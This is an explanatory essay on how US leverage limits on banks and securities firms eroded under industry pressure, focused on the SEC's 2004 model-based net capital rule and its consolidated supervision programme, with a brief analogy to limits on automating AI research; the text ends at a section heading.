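# Erosion of leverage limits under industry pressure, from the 2004 SEC net capital change to eSLR relief

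## What a leverage limit is and how one can be loosened

A leverage limit is a rule that caps how much a financial firm may borrow against its own capital. Banks and securities firms fund most of their assets with borrowed money, and the limit sets the minimum share that must come from their owners. US regulators have imposed leverage ratios on banks since the 1980s and have loosened such limits several times. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises securities firms, changed how the largest of them calculated their capital. Between 2018 and 2021 Congress and the banking agencies excluded certain safe assets from one of the ratios that large banks must meet. Since April 2026 the eight US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important have faced a lower leverage requirement.

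People still disagree about the effects of these changes, especially whether the 2004 change let investment banks take on much more debt before the 2008 crisis. They also disagree about how much of the loosening came from lobbying and competition, and how much from regulators sincerely concluding that a rule was badly set. People have recently also used this history to judge whether limits on using AI to automate AI research would survive commercial pressure.

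### What leverage does to a loss

Leverage is a firm's total assets divided by its equity, the part of the balance sheet that belongs to the owners. (Some writers divide debt by equity, which gives a figure one lower.) GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the example of a firm with $100 of assets, $20 of equity and $80 of debt, so its leverage is 5. If the assets fall by 10%, the firm still owes $80, so its equity halves to $10. If they rise by 10% instead, its equity grows to $30.

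A percentage fall in a firm's assets reduces its owners' equity by that percentage times the firm's leverage, so a fall of one divided by the leverage wipes out that equity. This takes a 4% fall at 25 times leverage and about 8.3% at 12 times. Those levels are realistic, since by GAO's count five large investment-bank groups together had leverage of 24.8 times in 2005 and five large commercial-bank groups 12.2 times. The ratio does not measure how likely such a fall is. A firm with no debt and a very risky asset can be in more danger than a firm that has borrowed heavily to hold a safe one. Derivatives can also increase a firm's exposure without adding any debt to its balance sheet.

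In the GAO example, the loss also raised leverage from 5 to 9, although the firm borrowed nothing more. A firm that wants its old ratio back, or whose lender or regulator insists on it, must either raise equity, which is hard in a crisis, or sell assets and repay debt. The sale must be much larger than the loss, because it equals the loss multiplied by one less than the original leverage. A firm with 1,000 of assets at 25 times leverage has 40 of equity. A 1% fall in asset values leaves it with 990 of assets and 30 of equity, which is 33 times leverage. To get back to 25 times, it must sell 240 of assets, leaving 750. At 12 times leverage, the same fall would force sales of 110.

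Those sales spread one firm's losses to others. If buyers are scarce, the selling pushes the asset's price down. Other firms that hold the asset and value it at market prices then book losses, and the leveraged ones have to sell too. Lenders who hold the asset as collateral ask for more collateral, which forces further sales. In the last quarter of 2008, US broker-dealers cut their assets by nearly $785 billion. Banks can also pass losses on by lending less. GAO reviewed one estimate that $250 billion of mortgage losses would lead to about $1 trillion less lending, but advised readers to treat it with caution.

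How much of the 2008 price collapse was caused by forced selling is less clear than the arithmetic behind it. SEC staff and officials of two securities firms told GAO that forced selling had driven downward spirals in some mortgage and debt markets. Federal Reserve staff thought the declines generally came from firms pricing assets with models when nobody was trading. Prices may also have been returning to sensible levels after a bubble. GAO did not try to estimate how much each factor contributed.

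One reason to limit leverage is that a firm choosing its own leverage considers its own losses but has little reason to consider the losses its asset sales would cause elsewhere. Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2011), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, call this a negative externality that firms with thin capital cushions may impose on one another. Taxpayers are also exposed, because the government protects depositors when a bank fails.

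### Limits that ignore risk and limits that weigh it

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 of assets: 400 of business loans, 400 of US Treasury securities and 200 on deposit at the Federal Reserve. It has 950 of debt and 50 of capital. A rule requires capital of at least 5% of assets, which is 50, so the bank has just enough.

A leverage limit does not adjust for risk, so a dollar of Treasury securities uses up as much of a bank's capital as a dollar lent to a struggling restaurant. Large US banks face two such limits. Both measure Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity and absorbs losses first. The Tier 1 leverage ratio divides this capital by average total assets and has a 4% minimum. The supplementary leverage ratio (SLR) divides it by total leverage exposure, which also includes some off-balance-sheet commitments, and has a 3% minimum. The enhanced supplementary leverage ratio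 (eSLR) requires the largest banks to keep more than 3%.

A risk-based requirement makes riskier assets count for more. Suppose the hypothetical bank must also hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and that loans count in full while Treasury securities and Federal Reserve deposits count for nothing. Its risk-weighted assets are then 400, so it must hold 40 in capital.

The binding requirement is whichever one is highest at the time. Here it is the 5% rule, which requires 50 of capital, while the risk-based rule requires 40. The bank can therefore sell 100 of Treasury securities and lend out the proceeds, which makes it riskier, and still need exactly 50 of capital. Once its loans pass 500, the risk-based requirement becomes the binding one, and each further loan requires more capital.

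The three federal banking agencies based much of their case for lowering the eSLR on this effect. In the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), they wrote that the supplementary ratio, which they wanted to be a backstop, was the binding Tier 1 requirement for almost all of the largest groups and discouraged them from low-risk, low-return business such as dealing in Treasury securities.

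The argument for the cruder rule is that risk weights can be wrong. Scott (2023), in *Belts and Suspenders*, an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, gives the standard example. Before 2008, banks held highly rated mortgage securities partly because they paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the securities then lost far more than anyone had allowed for. Almost everyone in this debate wants both kinds of rule, but they disagree about which should bind in ordinary years. The regulator decides that by choosing how high to set each requirement. A backstop has little effect until the risk weights turn out to be wrong, so before then it can easily look like a needless cost.

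### Which company the limit covers

A large financial group consists of several companies. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers and for itself. A bank takes deposits and makes loans. A holding company owns the others, and its published accounts cover the whole group.

Different agencies supervise different companies within a financial group, according to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). The SEC supervises broker-dealers, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises those that have not. State regulators also supervise both kinds of state-chartered bank. Bank holding companies are supervised by the Federal Reserve.

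So a limit on one company does not limit its whole group. The SEC's main tool, the net capital rule, requires a broker-dealer to keep a minimum of liquid capital after haircuts, which are percentage deductions for possible falls in the price of its securities. A broker-dealer can comply while its parent borrows heavily to fund other subsidiaries, and the 24.8 times leverage above is for parent companies. In 2004 the Federal Reserve supervised bank holding companies, which left out groups that owned a broker-dealer but no bank. The SEC's 2004 rule was partly an attempt to fill that gap.

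Leverage requirements on a bank can also affect its parent. Scott studied 34 large holding companies and found that risk-based rules still mostly determined how much capital they needed. Where leverage rules mattered, though, the requirements on the bank subsidiaries drove the parents' leverage capital. Until the 2025 rule changed the eSLR, the parent of a systemically important group needed a ratio above 5% to avoid restrictions on its payouts, while its insured bank needed 6% to count as "well capitalized".

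### Five routes of loosening

The hypothetical bank is at its leverage limit. Under the existing rule, it can grow by raising capital, and 10 more would support another 200 of assets. It can also grow without raising capital if the rule changes in one of five ways.

The regulator can loosen the limit by changing how it measures assets or capital. Suppose it lets the bank value its exposure with an internal model, and the model counts the 1,000 of assets as 800 because some positions offset others. The capital required by the 5% minimum falls to 40. If the model keeps shrinking assets at the same rate, 50 of capital can support 1,250 of assets, and leverage can rise from 20 to 25 although the minimum is still 5%. Measuring capital more generously has the same effect. The SEC's 2004 rule did this by letting the largest broker-dealers use their own models to calculate deductions from capital.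 A new measure may be better than the old one, but GAO found that many institutions had applied their pre-crisis models in ways that badly underestimated their risks.

Excluding some assets from the count is a blunter way to loosen the limit. If deposits at the Federal Reserve no longer count, the bank has 800 of counted assets, needs 40 of capital, and can add 200 of any asset, for a total of 1,200. It can also add further deposits at the Federal Reserve without limit, because they aren't counted. In April 2020, regulators excluded Treasury securities and Federal Reserve deposits from the supplementary leverage ratio for a year.

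A lower required ratio is the easiest change for an outsider to spot. At 4%, the bank's 50 of capital supports 1,250 of assets. The 2025 eSLR rule lowered the requirement by replacing a fixed number with a formula, so the size of the cut differs from bank to bank.

A limit can also be loosened by keeping the number the same and making the penalty for a breach milder. Suppose the 5% minimum stays, but a bank below it only has to restrict its dividends and faces serious penalties only below 3%. A bank willing to accept smaller dividends can now hold 1,667 of assets on 50 of capital, which is 33 times leverage, and a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. The 2025 rule made a similar change for the insured banks inside the largest groups. They used to lose their "well capitalized" status if they fell short of the enhanced standard, and now they face limits on dividends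 and some bonuses. A serious argument for milder penalties is that a strict limit makes firms sell assets or stop lending just when prices are falling. The agencies expect the new version to give early warning and to make cuts in lending less likely. However, it also lets a firm stay below the standard in good times if it is willing to accept the restrictions.

Last, the regulator can replace the limit with supervision. It waives the 5% requirement for a bank that opens its books to examiners, who then judge how much capital is enough. With no fixed ratio, leverage depends on how many examiners there are, how good they are, and whether they are willing to refuse. If they accept 1,400 of assets, leverage is 28. The SEC's 2004 programme offered a similar bargain, in which investment-bank groups accepted supervision of the whole group in return for the new capital calculation.

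| Route | Change for the invented bank | Assets that 50 of capital can carry | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% of all assets | 1,000 | 20 |
| Change the measurement | Model counts assets at 80% of their value | 1,250 | 25 |
| Exclude items | 200 of Federal Reserve deposits left out | 1,200, plus unlimited further deposits there | 24 or more |
| Lower the ratio | 4% in place of 5% | 1,250 | 25 |
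| Soften the consequence | Only dividend limits between 5% and 3% | 1,667 | 33 |
| Exchange for supervision | Examiners decide | Whatever they accept | No fixed cap |

The risk-based requirement still applies in all of these cases. At 10%, 50 of capital supports 500 of loans, so the bank can grow to 1,250 in its present mix, and any growth beyond that has to come from Treasury securities or Federal Reserve deposits. The effect of loosening one limit therefore depends on which limit binds next, and a regulator who relaxes both at once allows far more growth than either change would alone.

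### AI research automation

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, including building their own successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It stresses that automation comes in degrees, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Automation is well under way. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work. Here, "led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised, corrected and approved.

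Leverage and automation both amplify an activity that is already under way. Borrowing enlarges a firm's position, so its gains and losses both grow relative to its capital. Automation speeds up research, and Chan and colleagues expect that it could bring forward the benefits of AI and its destructive capabilities alike, but they do not know which it would favour. In both cases, a firm that holds back while its rivals press on may fall behind. We need to examine the financial record before we can judge whether the two are similar enough to teach anything about limits.

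## How the SEC's 2004 rule changed the capital calculation

A broker-dealer holds cash and securities that belong to its customers, who need them back quickly if it fails. According to the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), the release that set out the change, the net capital rule exists mainly to protect customers and other market participants when a broker-dealer fails. The rule is also meant to let a troubled firm sell its assets and close without a formal proceeding or money from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers of failed brokers.

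The net capital rule tests whether a firm could sell its assets and pay its debts. Unlike a true leverage limit, it does not compare total assets with equity. The SEC adopted the uniform version of the rule in 1975, and the calculation still starts with a firm's equity and ends with a required minimum. The 2004 change mostly affected the haircuts, which are applied between those two steps.

### From equity to net capital

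A broker-dealer starts with its equity, valuing its securities at market prices. It adds certain loans whose lenders have agreed to be repaid after its other creditors. It then subtracts the full value of assets that it could not quickly turn into cash. These include most unsecured debts owed to the firm and securities with no "ready market", meaning that a seller could not get a price for them almost at once. The amount left is its tentative net capital.

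The firm then takes deductions, called haircuts, from the value of its securities. Under the standard rule, these are 15% for a stock portfolio and 6% for a 30-year Treasury bond. In American Banker's *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books*, Lee Pickard, who helped design the rule and once headed the SEC division that oversees broker-dealers, also lists 4.5% for a ten-year government bond and 7% for other debt securities that mature in five to ten years. Large holdings of a single security require an additional deduction. The amount left is the firm's net capital.

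A hypothetical broker-dealer has $8 billion of tentative net capital and owns $20 billion of stocks and $10 billion of 30-year Treasury bonds. The haircuts are $3 billion on the stocks and $0.6 billion on the bonds, so its net capital is $8 billion minus $3.6 billion, or $4.4 billion.

Haircuts limit how much a firm can own, even though the rule has no explicit cap on positions. Each dollar of stock uses up 15 cents of capital, so a dollar of capital can support at most $6.67 of stock, or $16.67 of 30-year Treasury bonds, whether the firm buys them with its own money or borrowed money. The limit applies at all times. According to FINRA's *SEA Rule 15c3-1 and Related Interpretations* (2025), an annotated text of the rule from the industry's self-regulatory body, a firm must have enough capital to cover the haircut before it buys, even if it plans to sell the same day.

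The fixed percentage haircuts were crude, but the SEC explained in its release that they left firms with capital against operational problems, leverage and cash shortages as well as falling prices. Any replacement that measured only market and credit risk would lose that protection unless the SEC restored it elsewhere in the rule.

### The required minimum

Before 2004 a broker-dealer could choose between two tests of whether its net capital was large enough.

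Under the basic method, a firm's "aggregate indebtedness" may not exceed 15 times its net capital, which is the 15-to-1 limit that many accounts of the rule mention. During a firm's first year in business, the limit is 8 times. A firm must also send the SEC an early warning when the ratio passes 12.

Under the alternative method, a firm's net capital must be at least 2% of its "aggregate debit items", which are mainly amounts that customers owe to the firm, or $250,000 if that is higher. The SEC set the percentage at 4% in 1975 and halved it in 1982. A firm must warn the SEC if its net capital falls below 5% of these items. If customers owe the invented firm $60 billion, its minimum is $1.2 billion and its warning level is $3 billion.

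In practice, the early-warning level was the one that mattered. A firm that falls below it faces closer supervision and may not pay capital out to its owners, and no firm may make a payment that would take it below that level. The hypothetical firm has $4.4 billion, so its parent could withdraw $1.4 billion, ignoring the rule's other restrictions on withdrawals.

Large broker-dealers, including those of the five big independent investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley), used the alternative method, so neither the 15-to-1 limit nor the 12-to-1 warning applied to them. After the 2008 crisis, several well-known economists said the old rule had capped investment-bank leverage at 12 or 15 times. In 2009 Erik Sirri, who then ran the SEC division responsible for the rule, suggested that the figure of 12 probably came from the early-warning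 level of the basic method.

Even for the smaller firms that did use the basic method, 15-to-1 was a much looser limit than it sounds. Aggregate indebtedness excludes adequately collateralized debt, which is how broker-dealers do most of their borrowing. In a repurchase agreement, for example, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price, which amounts to a short loan against the security. A firm with $1 billion of net capital and $15 billion of unsecured debt has reached the limit, yet it can borrow another $50 billion through repurchase agreements without changing the ratio. Haircuts will eventually limit its borrowing if it buys securities with the money, but they may hardly affect it if it lends the money against good collateral.

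The alternative method is even less connected to total assets, because it counts only what customers owe and not the firm's other assets. With $4.4 billion of net capital, the hypothetical firm could have customer debts of $88 billion before an early warning and $220 billion before a breach. SEC data from 1980 suggest that the two tests did little to limit overall borrowing. The combined debt of US broker-dealers rose from about 7.5 times their equity in 1975, the year the uniform rule arrived, to about 18 times in 1979.

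The SEC changed the haircuts, which were the part of the rule that most directly limited a large firm's own trading positions.

### Models in place of fixed haircuts

The SEC proposed the change in October 2003, voted for it unanimously on 28 April 2004 and put it into effect on 20 August. Confusingly, it called the new option an "alternative method", the same name as the 1975 one. The 1975 method sets the minimum capital, while the 2004 method changes how a firm calculates the capital that it compares with the minimum. A large firm that took up the 2004 method still had to hold 2% of customer debts, with an early warning at 5%. The option was voluntary, but a firm that chose it had to accept SEC supervision of its whole group.

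Under the 2004 method, a firm replaces the fixed percentages with its own value-at-risk model. The model estimates the loss over ten business days that the firm should exceed only 1% of the time. A year has about 25 such periods, so the firm should expect a worse loss about once in four years. The firm multiplies the estimate by at least three and deducts the result from its tentative net capital.

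The multiplier was meant to leave the firm enough capital for bad markets. Every quarter the firm compared its model with the actual results on its positions, and a poor record raised the multiplier. The SEC also required the firm to use the same model to report risk to its senior managers, so that it could not keep a more favorable version for the regulator. An accounting firm had to review the model every year, and the model had to use at least one year of price history and account for market stress. For positions that a VaR model handled badly, a firm could ask to use the worst loss from a set of adverse scenarios.

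A model produces a smaller deduction than the fixed haircuts when roughly 22 standard deviations of the portfolio's daily result come to less than those haircuts. This assumes that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and that each day is independent of the last. The loss that the firm exceeds 1% of the time over ten days is then about 7.4 daily standard deviations (2.33 times the square root of ten), and the deduction is three times that loss.

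The hypothetical firm's old haircuts of $3.6 billion equal the model-based deduction for a $30 billion portfolio with a daily standard deviation of about $163 million, or 0.54%. The deduction is smaller if the portfolio is less volatile and larger if it is more volatile, so using a model did not guarantee relief. If the stocks have a daily standard deviation of 1%, the deduction for them alone would be $4.4 billion, compared with $3 billion under the fixed haircut. At 0.5%, it would be $2.2 billion.

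A firm could gain from the 2004 method if its positions offset one another, since the model measures the whole portfolio together. This is a fair argument for models, because a hedged portfolio is safer than an unhedged one of the same size. A firm could also gain because markets had been quiet, which is much harder to defend. The fixed haircut on a stock portfolio is always 15%, but the model's deduction falls by half if measured volatility falls by half. A firm can therefore add positions at the end of a calm period without new capital, then find itself short of capital when volatility returns. The stress requirement should have softened this effect, but the release did not set a minimum severity for the stress.

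### Securities that nobody was trading

The October 2003 proposal would generally have barred firms from using models for securities with no ready market and bonds below investment grade. Commenters accepted that such securities may lack enough price history for accurate modelling, but objected that a firm should have the chance to show that its model captured the risks. The SEC agreed and dropped the restriction.

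The rule made the most difference per dollar for securities with no ready market. Suppose a firm holds $1 billion of mortgage securities of this kind. Under the standard rule it deducts the full $1 billion. If it gets approval to use a model, and the securities' recorded prices have a daily standard deviation of only 0.1%, perhaps because hardly anyone trades them, the deduction is 22 times 0.1%, or 2.2%, which is $22 million. If the model left out the risk specific to each security, as opposed to the market as a whole, the SEC would set an additional charge case by case. The main thing missing from this calculation is how large those charges were in practice.

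The 2004 rule treated derivatives similarly. When a counterparty owed a firm money on a derivative and had posted no collateral, the standard rule required the firm to deduct the full amount. Under the 2004 method, the firm multiplied its exposure by a weight for the counterparty's credit quality and then by 8%. With a weight of 20%, the lowest in the proposal, an exposure of $100 million meant a deduction of $1.6 million. The rule added charges for large exposures to one counterparty and for large total unsecured exposure. The proposal had set the threshold for total exposure at 15% of tentative net capital, but commenters called this onerous and the final rule raised it to 50%.

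The SEC also gave up a plan to introduce models gradually over at least 18 months, after commenters complained about the cost. The final rule was stricter than the proposal in a few respects. For example, firms had to test their credit models against at least 80 counterparties instead of 40. But the SEC itself expected the deductions for market and credit risk to fall substantially, and it wrote that counting illiquid securities and unsecured debts as capital would lower the rule's standard of liquidity.

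### The new minimums

To compensate, the SEC required a firm that used models to keep at least $1 billion of tentative net capital and $500 million of net capital at all times. The firm also had to notify the SEC the same day if its tentative net capital fell below $5 billion.

The proposal had included only the $1 billion and $500 million minimums. The SEC added the $5 billion warning because the final rule might allow smaller deductions than the proposal, and it based the figure on how much capital the likely applicants already had. Under the rule, the SEC would consider whether to act if a firm's capital fell below $5 billion, although some accounts, including Pickard's American Banker article, describe that figure as the entry requirement. The SEC could then restrict the firm's business, ask for a plan to raise capital, or put some or all of its positions back on fixed haircuts. It could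 also exempt a firm from the warning.

The dollar amounts were a weaker safeguard than they appear, because the SEC changed the definition of tentative net capital in the same release. Under the standard rule, a firm deducts securities with no ready market before calculating tentative net capital. Under the 2004 method, those securities count towards it if the SEC has approved a model for them, and so do unsecured claims on derivatives. A firm with $4 billion of tentative net capital under the old definition and $1.5 billion of such securities with an approved model would report $5.5 billion and would not have to warn the SEC. Only six broker-dealers reported $5 billion or more in September 2003, but the SEC expected 11 to apply, partly because some firms' figures would be higher under the new definition.

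### A 40% cut in haircuts

In the 2003 proposal the SEC estimated that firms using models would reduce their deductions by about 40% on average, and it repeated the figure in the final release. Using data from the third quarter of 2003, it estimated that the 11 firms could reduce their haircuts by about $13 billion in total. If both figures are right, the firms' haircuts came to about $32 billion before the change.

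The 40% is a forecast, and the SEC acknowledged that it was rough. Firms with larger deductions would probably see larger percentage cuts. Most firms held more capital than the rule required, so a lower requirement might not lead them to hold less. They might also change their positions once some required less capital. The estimate dates from the stricter proposal, before the SEC allowed models for securities with no ready market, so if anything it was probably too low for the final rule.

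For the invented firm, a 40% cut reduces haircuts from $3.6 billion to $2.16 billion. Its net capital rises from $4.4 billion to $5.84 billion, although it has made no trades and raised no money. The early-warning level is still $3 billion, so the amount its parent can withdraw rises from $1.4 billion to $2.84 billion. This $1.44 billion increase equals the reduction in haircuts.

This withdrawal would leave the firm with $5.16 billion of tentative net capital, just above the $5 billion level below which it must notify the SEC. If customers owed the firm $40 billion instead of $60 billion, the 5% level would be $2 billion. The parent could then take out $2.4 billion under the old haircuts, or $3.84 billion under the new ones if the 5% level were the only limit. But it could take out only $3 billion before the firm had to notify the SEC, so the gain from the new haircuts would shrink from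 $1.44 billion to $0.6 billion.

The firm could also keep the same capital and expand its portfolio. Its average haircut has fallen from 12% to 7.2%, so the $3.6 billion that used to support a $30 billion portfolio can now support a $50 billion portfolio with the same mix. The minimum is still 2% of customer debts, but the rule loosened the requirement by changing how capital is measured.

The 40% reduction in the example is an average for real trading firms, which use hedges and short positions. For the invented portfolio, it implies a daily standard deviation of about $98 million, or a third of 1% of the portfolio's value. A firm that held $20 billion of stocks outright would usually see larger swings, and would need hedges or a very calm market to get the full reduction.

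The SEC listed the freedom to move capital as a benefit. It expected firms to shift money from the broker-dealer to affiliates that could earn about 0.2 percentage points more on it, or $26 million a year on $13 billion. That is small next to the $88 million the SEC thought the 11 firms would have to spend on computer systems. But the estimate leaves out what an affiliate could earn by borrowing against the capital. At 24.8 times leverage, the 2005 figure for the five large investment-bank groups, $13 billion of equity would support about $320 billion of assets. That is an upper limit, since lenders would have to agree and the capital was already part of the group's equity before it moved.

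Elsewhere in the same release, the SEC warned that a parent might take capital out of its broker-dealer to rescue a struggling affiliate. The SEC wrote that this would not in itself break the net capital rule, but could make the broker-dealer more likely to fail in volatile markets. It addressed this risk by supervising the parent, so the safety of the relief depended on that supervision.

### The 2010 tightening and the rule today

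The SEC ended its supervision of the investment-bank groups in September 2008. By then or soon afterwards, all five had failed, found a buyer or become bank holding companies. But the broker-dealers that had adopted the 2004 method of calculating capital kept using it under their new parents.

In *Testimony Concerning the State of the Financial Crisis*, Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told the official inquiry into the crisis that the capital standards had depended heavily on models the firms built themselves. Those models used pre-crisis assumptions about volatility and about how prices move together, which did not necessarily hold once the crisis began. Some assets that everyone had treated as liquid turned out not to be. She was describing mainly the international standards for the parent companies, but the broker-dealers' models relied on the same kind of assumptions.

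In December 2009 SEC staff told the firms that from 1 January 2010 they would have to take standard charges on their less liquid mortgage securities and other asset-backed securities, instead of using models. In the earlier example of $1 billion of mortgage securities with no ready market, this raises the deduction from $22 million back to the full $1 billion. Schapiro expected the change to increase the capital that firms held against these securities and to reduce their reliance on VaR. It reversed the most generous part of the 2004 rule for the kind of asset that had just caused the losses, but firms could keep using models for their other positions.

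Pickard thought this was too little. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, he complained that six of the largest broker-dealers were still using the 2004 method while about 5,000 others followed the traditional rule, and he wanted the SEC to consider returning to fixed charges on every security. He argued that Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns would probably have built up smaller positions in mortgage securities under the old haircuts. The arithmetic above supports him for securities that a broker-dealer itself held and that its model treated as low-risk. But his American Banker article gives no figures for the charges the firms' models produced, and he only presumes that the models permitted the build-up. His argument also does not cover assets in other subsidiaries, which were never subject to the net capital rule.

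The SEC (2019) kept the models but raised the minimums around them. According to the annotated FINRA text of March 2025, a firm that uses models now needs at least $5 billion of tentative net capital, five times the 2004 minimum, and must notify the SEC if it has less than $6 billion. Its net capital must be at least $1 billion or the usual 2% of customer debts plus a new charge for swaps, whichever is greater. The SEC also capped the gentler treatment of uncollateralised derivatives at 10% of tentative net capital, below the 15% threshold in the 2003 proposal.

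The table shows how these changes affect the invented firm, which has $8 billion of tentative net capital and $60 billion of customer debts throughout, and no swaps business.

| Rules | Haircuts | Net capital | Parent can withdraw before a warning is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed haircuts, before 2004 | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Models, 2004 thresholds | $2.16 billion | $5.84 billion | $2.84 billion |
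| Models, current thresholds | $2.16 billion | $5.84 billion | $2 billion |

For this firm, the higher thresholds reverse a little over half of what the parent gained in 2004. They restrain larger broker-dealers less. A broker-dealer with $20 billion of tentative net capital is far above the $6 billion warning level, so its model still largely determines how much it can own and how much its parent can withdraw.

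## Why the SEC gave capital relief in exchange for voluntary supervision

The SEC allowed smaller haircuts because it wanted to see the risks inside the investment banks' parent companies, over which it had no legal power. The firms wanted to calculate capital with their own models, and they needed a supervisor for the whole group to avoid higher costs in Europe. Joining was voluntary, so the SEC had to offer terms the firms would accept.

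### What the firms asked for

The firms had sought model-based capital rules for years before Europe gave them a reason to want a supervisor. On 29 February 2000 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the future of financial markets. The hearing notice from the SEC (2000) lists the heads of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley among the witnesses. Henry Paulson, who ran Goldman Sachs and later became Treasury Secretary, told the senators that global firms had urged the SEC for many years to reform its net capital rule. He called this the "single most important factor in driving significant parts of our business offshore", according to a passage reproduced on the blog This Modern World.

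Paulson asked for "more efficient use of capital", which means holding less capital against the same positions. His quoted words do not mention leverage, though the blog treats the testimony as a plea to borrow much more. He also acknowledged the SEC's condition that only firms with strong risk controls could use models. Capital was a side issue at the hearing. The executives mainly wanted the government to make competing stock markets work together more closely, according to Investment Executive's *Top Wall St. executives urge a trading overhaul*.

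The deadline came from the European Union, whose Financial Conglomerates Directive of December 2002 required supervision of whole financial groups from 2005. A foreign group had to show that its home regulator supervised it to an equivalent standard. The SEC reported in 2004 that US firms feared extra capital charges in Europe, or an order to put their European businesses under a separate holding company. That company would need its own capital, which the group could not easily use elsewhere.

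Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the programme from 2006 to 2009, described the threat more starkly in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021), saying that the firms could not have done business in Europe without a group supervisor. But he also said that they could have walled off their European affiliates at a high cost. The directive therefore left them able to operate in Europe, but at greater expense.

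The Federal Reserve was the natural choice of supervisor. Any of the investment banks could have come under its supervision by buying a small bank, which would have made the parent a bank holding company. Sirri said the firms did not want this. He did not explain why, but he described Federal Reserve examiners as more or less living at the banks they oversee. Bank holding companies also face legal limits on owning non-financial businesses, which may have mattered as much. A couple of the investment banks already had a group supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and their parents. Sirri said it did little supervision of these groups.

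The SEC therefore had something the firms badly needed, but it still gave them capital relief. One reason is that the firms had other options, including the Federal Reserve, even if they disliked those options. Another is that the SEC did not see the relief purely as a way to get the firms to accept supervision. Its release said the new method responded to the firms' requests and would encourage them to manage risk better.

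### What the SEC could not get by law

The broker-dealer was only a small part of each group. Sirri said that a firm like Lehman Brothers might have 1,000 subsidiaries, and that the firms deliberately kept their riskiest positions, such as illiquid loans and some mortgage derivatives, outside the regulated companies. The SEC had learned from the 1990 collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert that a troubled parent can bring down a healthy broker-dealer, because customers stop trading with it as soon as they doubt the parent. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which rewrote the law on financial groups, did not require anyone to supervise the parents of investment banks.

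The SEC could not order a broker-dealer's parent company to show its records, but it controlled the broker-dealer's capital rule, so it made the parent's consent to supervision a condition of using the new method. Some commenters on the proposal doubted that the SEC had the legal authority to do this.

The proposal drew 20 comment letters. Five came from broker-dealers or their parents, five from bank holding companies, six from banking industry representatives, one from a securities industry representative, two from individuals and one from another regulator. Most commenters supported the use of models and asked for changes in the details. The Securities Industry Association (2004) sent a letter from a working group of globally active institutions, the kind of firm that stood to use the new method. Bank holding companies worried about answering to two supervisors, so the SEC exempted groups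 that already had a principal regulator from most of its requirements.

Only one comment letter questioned the use of models on the ground that it would lower broker-dealers' capital. The SEC's release did not name the writer, who was probably Leonard Bole of L.D.B. Consulting. His letter of 22 January 2004 appears on the SEC's list of comments. The near-absence of such objections is weak evidence that the rule was sound, because customers and lenders, who would have lost most from lower capital, had little reason to follow a technical proposal on haircuts.

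### How the supervision worked

The SEC called a group that accepted the terms a consolidated supervised entity (CSE). When the SEC proposed the rule in 2003, 28 broker-dealers had enough capital to meet its minimums. Seven groups joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised Citigroup and JP Morgan, so the SEC directly supervised the five independent investment banks.

A firm first applied for the exemption. SEC staff reviewed the application, and inspectors visited the firm to check its information and see whether its risk controls worked in practice. The commissioners then voted on an order approving the firm. They issued the orders for the five investment banks between December 2004 and November 2005, with Bear Stearns last.

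The parent had to calculate its capital every month under the standards of the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that sets international bank rules. The firm had to tell the SEC if its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets fell, or seemed likely to fall, below 10%, the Federal Reserve's threshold for calling a bank holding company "well capitalized". The parent also sent the SEC the risk reports that its senior managers used, and it had to let SEC examiners inspect any part of the group that had no other main regulator.

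The 10% threshold did little to limit leverage. Before its collapse, Bear Stearns had about 33 times as many assets as equity, so its equity was about 3% of its assets, yet it stayed above the threshold throughout. If its Basel capital equaled its equity, it could pass the 10% test as long as its risk-weighted assets were less than about 30% of its total assets.

The SEC added a liquidity requirement because investment banks, unlike commercial banks, could not count on loans from the central bank. Each parent had to have enough cash and easily sold assets to survive for a year without new unsecured borrowing. Under agreements with Britain's Financial Services Authority in April 2006, four of the five firms each had to keep a pool of at least $10 billion, and Bear Stearns, the smallest, had to keep $5 billion.

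This test assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral. A hypothetical investment bank has $300 billion of assets, funded with $12 billion of equity, $88 billion of unsecured debt and $200 billion of overnight repurchase agreements. If $14 billion of the unsecured debt falls due within a year, a $15 billion liquidity pool passes the test. But if lenders refuse to renew a tenth of the repurchase agreements, the firm must repay $20 billion the next day. The pool is too small to cover this, so the firm must immediately sell the securities it gets back or find another lender.

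A small staff handled day-to-day supervision. A team of three "monitors" followed each firm, mainly through regular meetings and the firm's own reports, and wrote monthly memos to their superiors. There were about 13 monitors in all, with another seven people to carry out inspections.

When the monitors saw a problem, they could ask the firm to fix it. The SEC could also put the broker-dealer back on fixed haircuts, but it had no comparable power over the parent, and Sirri said it could not have controlled the parent's leverage. Its strongest threat was to withdraw the exemption. That would have ended the firm's capital relief and possibly its standing in Europe, but it would also have ended the SEC's ability to monitor the parent.

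### What the auditors found at Bear Stearns

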